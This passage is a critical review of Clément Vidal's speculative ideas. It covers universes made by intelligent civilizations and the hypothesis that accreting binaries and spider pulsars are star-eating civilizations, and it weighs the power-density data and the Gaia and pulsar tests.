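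Others had proposed versions of this before him. Louis Crane suggested in 1994 that advanced civilizations would make black holes for practical reasons, such as energy, and so produce new universes unintentionally. The cosmologist Edward Harrison's 1995 paper "The Natural Selection of Universes Containing Intelligent Life" combined Smolin's theory with research on making universes in a laboratory. Richard Dawkins tentatively raised the same possibility in 1997. James Gardner wrote the first book on the idea, *Biocosm*, in 2003. He compared the universe to the self-copying machine described by the mathematician John von Neumann, with the physical constants as its blueprint and intelligent life as the part that copies the blueprint for the next machine.

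Vidal's main addition is to separate the different amounts of control that makers might have.

| Level | What intelligent beings do |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing. Black holes produce universes without help, as in Smolin's theory. |
| Accidental | They make black holes for energy, and new universes are a by-product. |
| Artificial black hole production | They make universes on purpose but don't influence them. |
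| Cosmic breeder | They nudge the constants in a chosen direction. |
| Cosmic engineer | They set the constants precisely. |
| God player | They can make any possible universe, even one with magic. |

The breeder is the closest to artificial selection on Earth. People bred dogs from wolves without understanding genetics, so Vidal thinks cosmic breeders could work without a complete theory of universes. But dog breeders can look at the puppies and choose which to breed. Vidal says a new universe would probably have no causal contact with its parent, so its makers would never find out what they had made. They could select only among their simulations, and would have to trust that these were accurate for conditions nobody had observed.

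### Objections and replies

Rüdiger Vaas, a German philosopher and science writer, criticized the idea in *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) and in a shorter 2012 paper. He asked whether the universe is fine-tuned and, if it is, whether artificial selection would convincingly explain it. Vidal answers him at length in *The Beginning and the End*.

Vaas's most damaging point is that the theory explains something complex, our universe, by something even more complex, a civilization able to make universes. Normally an explanation should be simpler than what it explains. Vidal concedes this but says the rule doesn't hold for ultimate explanations. He also agrees with Vaas that Smolin's theory is simpler if the only question is why the constants have their values, but he wants to know as well what intelligent life is for and how it could survive the end of the universe. He compares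 a dozen or so candidate explanations and finds that only God, artificial selection and the physicist Frank Tipler's theory of a future computational resurrection deal with the origin, the future and the meaning of life together.

That makes the idea interesting, but it's a poor reason to believe it, because a theory that explains more also depends on more claims, any of which could be wrong.

If intelligence makes universes, who made the first makers? Vidal points out, fairly, that people can ask the same about God or a multiverse. His own answer is an endless cycle with no first universe. He adds that universes must not become better tuned from one cycle to the next, because we would then have to explain how an earlier, simpler universe produced makers.

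This last assumption may weaken his argument more than he realizes. Natural selection explains the eye as the result of small improvements that accumulated over many generations. If universes never improve, each one has the right constants only because the one before it did. The cycle could preserve those constants, but selection would no longer explain where they came from.

Vidal denies that this is just intelligent design under another name, because his makers belong to nature and have to work within physical limits. He speaks of "making" a universe and avoids "creating", a word that suggests making something from nothing. This distinction does remove the supernatural. But Vidal objects to God as an explanation of fine-tuning because God can explain anything, and unknown engineers can explain nearly as much unless somebody works out what they could and couldn't have done.

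Thermodynamics raises a different problem: usable energy runs down, so an endless series of universes needs a fresh supply each time. Vidal calls this problem "exquisitely difficult". His best suggestion is that matter becomes so dense when a universe forms that no trace of the old disorder survives. Some physicists have considered such a reset, but nobody has shown that it happens.

No one knows how to make a universe. Edward Farhi and Alan Guth studied the problem in 1987 and found that it would take an energy density far beyond present technology. Vidal replies that science is advancing quickly and that black holes, which are extremely dense, are good candidates for making one. Faster computers improve simulations, but they don't bring anyone closer to making a real universe.

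Gardner offered four predictions as tests: astronomers will find extraterrestrial intelligence, species other than primates will evolve towards sentience, artificial-life research will produce a conscious artifact, and an intelligence greater than human will emerge. Vidal considers them too general, and all four could come true in a universe that nobody made.

Vidal can retreat to a weaker version, in which people might make universes in the future but nobody made ours. This version is compatible with any account of the past, including God or a multiverse. Vaas objects that it would put our universe in a privileged position, at the start of the whole series. That seems a minor problem, since some universe would have to come first if the series had a beginning. The more serious problem is that the theory would no longer explain the constants of our universe, which was the problem Vidal started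 with.

### Selection with only one example

Darwin could compare thousands of species and watch breeders at work, but nobody has compared two universes. Dawkins pointed out the same difficulty for the Earth in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), when he criticized the idea that the planet regulates itself like an organism. For natural selection to produce such a planet, there would have to be many rival planets, and the badly regulated ones would have to die out.

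The global brain has no rivals either. Companies, ideas and computer programs compete within it, so selection may well improve its parts. But the whole won't necessarily work well, since a company can thrive by spreading rumours that leave everyone else less informed. Heylighen's circle offers a partial answer: selection can also be internal. Unstable arrangements fall apart and stable ones remain, even when there is only one system. Vidal thinks Smolin's theory really describes this kind of selection. But internal selection explains only why something lasts, not why a network would be intelligent or a universe good at reproducing.

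Vidal goes furthest beyond his teachers when he moves from the planet to the cosmos. He takes the idea of metasystem transitions from Valentin Turchin and Heylighen, and he connects the global brain with the noosphere, the layer of thought that the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined forming around the Earth. In a 2024 paper, "What Is the Noosphere?", Vidal considers it as a planetary superorganism and a major evolutionary transition. This line of thought has some precedent on Earth, where cells combined into animals and people into states. The idea of a universe-making civilization, which comes from Crane, Harrison, Gardner and Smart, has no such precedent.

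### The endless continuation of evolution

According to Vidal's profile at CLEA, science tries to stay free of values, which leaves people with the problem of how to give their lives meaning. Vidal wants a broader philosophical worldview to help with this problem. In *The Beginning and the End* he concludes that the ultimate good is the infinite continuation of the evolutionary process.

He starts with strategies that succeed in evolution. In computer tournaments of a simple cooperation game, tit-for-tat did well. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A more generous version that overlooks a third of betrayals did better in more realistic conditions. So cooperation can benefit even players who care only about themselves. But Vidal notes that such strategies can serve any purpose, good or bad, and that people often have good reasons to act against evolution, for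 example by having no children. He therefore looks for a direction in evolution and finds one in the growth of cooperation and complexity. He also adds three stages to a psychologist's account of human development. In these, people come to identify with evolution, then the cosmos and finally the infinite. He admits that no psychological research supports the new stages.

Something isn't good just because evolution tends towards it. If evolution had tended towards crueller and crueller parasites, few people would conclude that cruelty was good. To choose cooperation over parasitism, Vidal needs a standard that doesn't come from evolution. An endless process could also include endless suffering, which makes it a strange candidate for the ultimate good.

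It is easier to defend a more modest version, in which the continuation of life is good because of what it makes possible. Almost everything people value, such as knowledge or friendship, needs living beings to value it, so anyone who cares about these things has a reason to want life to continue. This would also explain why someone might make a universe they could never enter. Vidal compares it to having children, who continue life without extending their parents' lives.

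Vidal thinks people should start caring about the death of the universe now, and compares those who don't with the head of a coal company who leaves global warming to the next generation. The comparison isn't very good, because coal burned today warms the planet within decades, while the largest black holes may last for around 10⁹⁸ years. As long as humanity survives, our descendants would lose almost nothing if we left the problem to them.

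### Reviews

L. B. McHenry highly recommended the book to university students in *Choice*, an American magazine for academic libraries, in 2015. Laurent Alexandre called it "very beautiful" in *Le Monde* in 2014 and concluded from it that the ultimate goal of science is to fight the death of the universe. Losch (2015) reviewed it for the European Society for the Study of Science and Theology, whose members work on many of the same questions.

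Heylighen praised the book as "outstandingly clear, comprehensive and systematic", but he had supervised the thesis it came from. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick and the evolutionary theorist John Stewart also recommended it, and Vidal thanks both for shaping his ideas. Vaas, who had less reason to be favourable, published his criticism before the book came out, and Vidal credits him with stimulating much of the chapter on cosmological selection.

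## Star-eating civilizations: the hypothesis and its tests

When a star like the Sun runs out of fuel, it leaves a white dwarf, which packs much of the star's mass into a ball about the size of the Earth. Heavier stars leave a neutron star, only about 20 kilometres across, or a black hole. Many of these remnants have an ordinary star as a companion. If the two orbit closely enough, the remnant pulls gas off its companion. The gas heats up and shines as it falls, often in X-rays. Astronomers call this process accretion and such a pair an accreting binary.

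Vidal proposes that some of the dense objects in these pairs are civilizations that feed on their companion stars. He called them starivores in *The Beginning and the End* and later changed the word to stellivores.

### From two scales to a pair of stars

Vidal reaches this idea by extending two trends. The first is growth in energy use. In 1964 Kardashev defined a Type I civilization as one that uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, roughly humanity's consumption at the time. Type II uses about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the output of a star, and Type III about 4 × 10³⁷ watts, the output of a galaxy. If energy use grew by one percent a year, humanity would reach Type II around the year 5164. The Sun holds 99.8 percent of the solar system's mass, so a civilization that kept growing would eventually have to use its star as fuel.

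The second trend, measured by the Barrow scale, is toward smaller and denser technology. Vidal thinks it ends at the density of a black hole. A civilization at the top of both scales would be extremely dense and would consume a star. Vidal points out that astronomers had already found about 20 black holes drawing gas from a companion star. He then extends the argument to less advanced civilizations, which might be only as dense as a neutron star, a white dwarf or even a planet.

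This shows that a stellivore would look like an accreting binary, but not that any such binary is one. Stars often form in pairs and the heavier one dies first, so a lifeless galaxy would have plenty of these systems too. Vidal answers that a natural origin doesn't rule out later control. People build dams on natural rivers, for example.

Smart drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same inward trend. In his transcension hypothesis, advanced civilizations disappear into black holes and should therefore fall silent, whereas Vidal's stellivores are among the brightest X-ray sources in the galaxy. Vidal accepts that a very efficient civilization might need only a small black hole, and that looking for it would be like trying to spot nanotechnology on the Moon from the Earth. But he replies that human technology has become more efficient while also consuming more energy, and that a civilization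 has little reason to cut its energy use while billions of stars are still shining.

Vidal has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least as long as fuel is plentiful. If he is right, astronomers have been cataloguing extraterrestrials for decades without recognizing them, which would change the Fermi paradox considerably.

### Which binaries qualify

Each star in a pair has a Roche lobe, the region in which its own gravity can hold on to its gas. In a detached binary, both stars fit inside their lobes and exchange no gas. In a contact binary, both stars overflow their lobes, and they often merge. Vidal rules out both kinds because a detached binary has no metabolism and a contact binary is heading for equilibrium, which means death for a living thing.

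That leaves semi-detached binaries, in which only one star overflows and its gas flows to the other. Vidal adds two conditions. The system must expel some matter, as an animal gets rid of waste, and it must accrete intermittently, since an animal that never stopped eating would die. The second condition excludes the roughly two thirds of accreting neutron stars and black holes that accrete persistently, though Vidal admits that some may only seem persistent because astronomers haven't watched them for long enough.

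### How much energy flows through them

In *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature*, Vidal and Kadian (2026) calculated the power density of 179 accreting objects. For each object, they multiplied the mass that falls in each second by the speed of light squared and by an efficiency, the fraction of that mass which becomes energy. They then divided the result by the mass of the dense object alone because, under their hypothesis, the companion is only food.

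Take Z Camelopardalis, a white dwarf of 1.97 × 10³⁰ kilograms that accretes 2.40 × 10¹⁴ kilograms a second. Hydrogen fusion has an efficiency of 0.007, which gives:

0.007 × (2.40 × 10¹⁴) × (3.00 × 10⁸)² ÷ (1.97 × 10³⁰) ≈ 0.077 W/kg

| Objects | Number | Assumed efficiency | Average power density (W/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dwarfs, counting fusion | 130 | 0.007 | 0.144 |
| White dwarfs, counting only gravitational energy | 130 | 0.00023 | 0.0048 |
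| Neutron stars | 30 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Black holes in binaries | 19 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Supermassive black holes (control) | 16 | 0.057 | 0.48 |

Except for the lower white-dwarf figure, these averages lie between Chaisson's values for plants (0.09) and the human body (2).

The white-dwarf figure depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. The higher average assumes that all the accreted gas fuses, but in many of these systems the gas builds up for thousands of years and then explodes, ejecting much of its hydrogen unburned. If we count only the energy the gas releases as it falls onto the white dwarf, the average drops by a factor of 30.

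Vidal and Kadian also see a possible hierarchy, with power density rising from white dwarfs to neutron stars to black holes, as the Barrow scale would suggest. However, most of this rise comes from the efficiencies they assume. On average, the white dwarfs in the sample take in about 3.6 times as much gas as the neutron stars.

Vidal and Kadian used three control groups. As they would have hoped, young stars still gathering gas scored clearly lower than the candidates. But supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies scored higher than any of the candidate groups, and so did many white dwarfs that don't qualify as stellivores because they accrete steadily.

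The average of 0.144 includes twenty of these steady white dwarfs. They average about 0.52, while the other 110 white dwarfs average about 0.076, so the systems Vidal excludes score roughly seven times as high as the ones he keeps. The black hole sample has a similar problem because it includes Cygnus X-1, LMC X-1 and LMC X-3, which astronomers regard as persistent. Without them, its average falls from 0.41 to about 0.26.

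Vidal and Kadian suggest that the Earth as seen from space may be the fairer comparison. Dividing the sunlight that reaches the Earth by the planet's whole mass gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ watts per kilogram, which is far below any of these averages and about 7,000 times lower than the Sun's power density. An alien astronomer who searched for life by looking for high power density would therefore have chosen the Sun and missed the Earth's civilization.

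### Candles, geysers and living systems

Candles are a problem here too, because they have a higher power density than any object in the sample. Vidal and Kadian reply that a candle can't control its own flame and burns down to equilibrium. They conclude that high power density is necessary for life but not sufficient, and that the evidence has to come from signs of control.

A geyser is a harder case because it has a feedback loop. Underground heat boils the water in Old Faithful, steam throws the water out, and the vent refills. Vidal and Kadian answer that a geyser doesn't transform energy, but this is wrong, since it turns heat into motion. They also say that it erupts more predictably than an accreting binary, which is a weak argument because plenty of lifeless things, including the weather, are unpredictable. Finally, they say that a geyser has a single feedback cycle while living things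 have many. This is a good criterion, but to meet it an accreting binary would need to show feedback that physics can't easily account for.

Physics explains rather well why accretion switches on and off. In the standard model, cool gas moves slowly through the disc and piles up. When the disc gets hot enough, its hydrogen loses electrons, the gas becomes more viscous and pours inwards, and the disc empties and cools. If the companion supplies gas fast enough, the disc stays hot and accretion never stops. The model also explains why these steady systems have higher power densities than the intermittent ones. Guillaume Dubus and colleagues tested it in 2018 on about 130 white dwarfs and found that the steady and intermittent systems fell where it predicted. Vidal and Kadian took their white-dwarf data from that study.

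Vidal and Kadian give other possible signs of life:

- Some neutron stars burst twice within minutes, too soon to have gathered new fuel, so they must have had some in reserve.
- In three neutron stars, a weak burst comes a few seconds before a normal one, which might be anticipation.
- The gas that white dwarfs throw off in explosions contains heavy elements that the companion didn't supply, which might be waste.

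Each has a plausible natural explanation. An explosion can leave fuel unburned, and a small burst just before a large one may be its first stage. Most astrophysicists think that the heavy elements come from the white dwarf itself, which usually consists of carbon and oxygen, and that they mix into the gas before it explodes. The white dwarf T Pyxidis is a particular problem for the hypothesis because, as Bradley Schaefer found in 2026, it ejects more than eleven times the mass it accretes. Vidal and Kadian point out that this loss keeps it from exploding as a supernova, but an organism that lost so much more mass than it took in would not survive long.

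They then compare the binaries with a list of 20 subsystems that James Grier Miller, who had taught Smart, and Jessie Miller thought every living thing must have. They count up to 10 that are consistent with what astronomers see. Accretion serves as eating, the disc as storage, and jets and explosions as excretion. Reproduction is the most speculative, since it would mean making a new universe inside a black hole.

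Most of these matches are weak evidence of life, since a geyser also has a boundary, takes in water, stores it and expels it. The subsystems that handle information, such as memory and decision-making, would best distinguish a living thing from a geyser, but Vidal and Kadian acknowledge that nearly all of them are "crucially missing".

Vidal and Kadian also argue that astrophysical models can never really fail, because physics describes everything, living or not. Describing Albert Einstein as an object 172 centimetres tall would be correct but would miss everything interesting about him. But someone who knew that Einstein was alive could also predict things about him that his height would never suggest. Vidal and Kadian accept prediction as the test, and say that the stellivore hypothesis would be closer to being proven if its models predicted more than the astrophysical ones.

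### Do they travel towards food?

The most distinctive predictions are about motion. Vidal proposed in his book that if fast-moving binaries are alive, they should head for a nearby star to feed on next rather than move at random.

Vidal looks for this in spider pulsars. A pulsar is a spinning neutron star whose beam sweeps past the Earth, and matter pulled from a companion star can spin an old one up to hundreds of turns a second. Afterwards the pulsar's radiation may start to evaporate the companion. Astronomers named these systems after spiders that eat their mates. Black widows have companions of less than a tenth of the Sun's mass, and redbacks have heavier ones. The catalogue *SpiderCat* (2025) puts the known number at more than 100, and astronomers are still finding new types. AAS Nova's *Monthly Roundup* (2025) describes the second confirmed "huntsman", a spider pulsar with an evolved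 companion and a long orbit.

In 2024 Vidal suggested that some of these pulsars are spacecraft. Vidal and colleagues note that his was the first design for a stellar engine, a machine that moves a star, to use a binary. A stellivore would eat most of its companion, then use the rest as propellant to reach another star. The thrust would cancel out if the pulsar evaporated the companion evenly throughout the orbit, but would add up if it did so only at one point in each orbit. Choosing a different point would steer the system.

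Vidal, A. Nilipour, J. Hoang and Owen Johnson presented a test at a Penn State symposium in 2023. They used data from Gaia, a European spacecraft that mapped the positions and motions of more than a billion stars, to project the paths of spider pulsars into the future and look for encounters with other stars. The best-known result is that PSR J1959+2048, the first black widow discovered, may pass close to another star in about 420 years. In *X-Ray Binaries as Candidate Technosignatures* (2025), Vidal still marked this encounter as uncertain.

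One possible encounter is weak evidence. *A census of galactic spider binary millisecond pulsars* (2025) puts the pulsar about 1.73 kiloparsecs, or 5,600 light-years, away. A ten percent error in that distance would exceed 500 light-years, so two objects that seem to meet in the sky could be hundreds of light-years apart. Any path across a crowded field of stars will also pass near some of them by chance. To show that pulsars aim at stars, Vidal would need to compare the number of encounters with the number expected if the same pulsars moved in random directions. Vidal and Kadian say only that observations of spider pulsars are consistent with the prediction.

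The estimates for the engine are even less encouraging. Unless it is vastly more powerful than Vidal supposes, PSR J1959+2048 will fly past its target. To capture the target, the pulsar would have to lose more than 200 kilometres a second relative to it. If it braked steadily from now on, the trip would take about 840 years and require a deceleration of around 10⁻⁵ metres per second squared. Vidal's most optimistic engine, with exhaust at three quarters of the speed of light, reaches only 10⁻⁹. For this pulsar's estimated rate of evaporation, he gets 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which would change its speed by about one metre per second in ten million years.

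Astronomers already explain fast pulsars by the supernovae that form them. These explosions are often lopsided and kick the neutron star away, sometimes at hundreds of kilometres a second. Because the kicks aren't aimed at anything, the pulsars should move in random directions.

Vidal's other candidates are no stronger. The measured motion of PSR J1641+8049 across the sky fell from 39 to 2 milliarcseconds a year between two studies. Even if the pulsar were only one kiloparsec away, it would have had to slow by about 175 kilometres a second within a few years, so a measurement error is much more likely. Vidal himself acknowledges that the use of two different telescopes probably explains part of the change. PSR J2043+1711 has a small unexplained acceleration, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, which its discoverers attribute to a distant companion or a passing star.

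Vidal and Kadian also predict that faster binaries should have lighter companions, because they have nearly run out of food. Black widows do move faster on average than redbacks, but Vidal had already discussed this in 2024, so the prediction can't count as a successful forecast. He has also suggested that a pulsar might head for an empty region instead of a star, to serve as a navigation beacon there. If both destinations count as support, it is hard to see what direction would count against the hypothesis.

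Two of his other predictions are much better. One is that every spider pulsar's spin axis should line up with its direction of travel, as that of PSR J1959+2048 nearly does. A few clear misalignments would refute it. The other is that PSR J1959+2048 is slowing down in its travel through space. If it were braking hard enough to stop at its target, its motion across the sky would change within a decade by 0.3 or 0.4 milliarcseconds a year, several times the uncertainty of the best existing measurement.

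### What the Gaia limits cover

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia DR3 Limits on Stellar Engine Technosignatures in Nearby Stars*, searched for stars that something might be pushing sideways. They started with 406,984 fairly bright stars within 200 parsecs (about 650 light-years) and examined 8,890 whose paths appeared to curve steadily in Gaia's data. An ordinary unseen companion or errors in the data can produce such a curve. Using a model, they attributed about 64 percent of the cases to companions and 33 percent to errors, which left about 3 percent for anything else, including flaws in the model.

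They concluded from this with 95 percent confidence, assuming the model is right, that at most about 12 in a million of these stars accelerate sideways at more than 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ metres per second squared. They didn't identify any star as artificial.

This test barely constrains Vidal's engine. PSR J1959+2048 is more than eight times farther away than the sample's limit, and the acceleration threshold is 260,000 times what his most optimistic design would produce. Pulsar timing is far more sensitive, since it has already detected the tiny acceleration of PSR J2043+1711.

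An earlier search could have missed stellar engines for a different reason. Lingam and Loeb (2020), in *Constraints on the Abundance of 0.01c Stellar Engines in the Milky Way*, looked for stars moving at one percent of the speed of light. They found no good candidates in the region that Gaia had surveyed well, but a star that fast would cross the galaxy in about ten million years, so it could have already passed through that region and left.

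### Pulsars as a navigation system

Millisecond pulsars keep time so well that a spacecraft could use them as a galactic GPS. By comparing the arrival times of pulses from several pulsars, it could in principle work out its position to within about 100 metres. In *Pulsar Positioning System*, Vidal (2017) asks whether a civilization built this system. He proposes to study how the pulsars are spread through the galaxy, whether they are synchronized and whether their signals carry information.

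Usefulness alone is poor evidence of design. Sailors steered by the North Star for centuries, though nobody made it for navigation. Vidal accepts that the pulsars may be natural and argues that they would still be valuable as a shared standard of time and position. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on stellivores.

### Who supports the search

Much of the favourable literature comes from Vidal and his co-authors. He wrote the power-density paper with Kadian, was first author of the 2026 review that lists spider pulsars as candidates, and co-wrote the 2023 Gaia test. He also co-wrote *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2024), which calls a test of the stellivore hypothesis "challenging, but possible", so that isn't an outside opinion either.

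Vidal has independent support for a more modest claim. In *Possibilities for SETI at High Energy*, Lacki and DiKerby (2025) argue that searchers have neglected X-rays and gamma rays, and that neutron stars could be excellent places for extraterrestrials to operate, if they could survive there. Their argument is compatible with every known accreting binary being lifeless. Searching also takes little extra effort, because astronomers already observe these systems for other reasons.

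Vidal announced the High Energy Astrobiology Prize to encourage scientists to assess the hypothesis, in the same chapter of his book that presents it. His 2025 slides don't mention the prize, but he ends them by asking the audience what they think and giving his email address.
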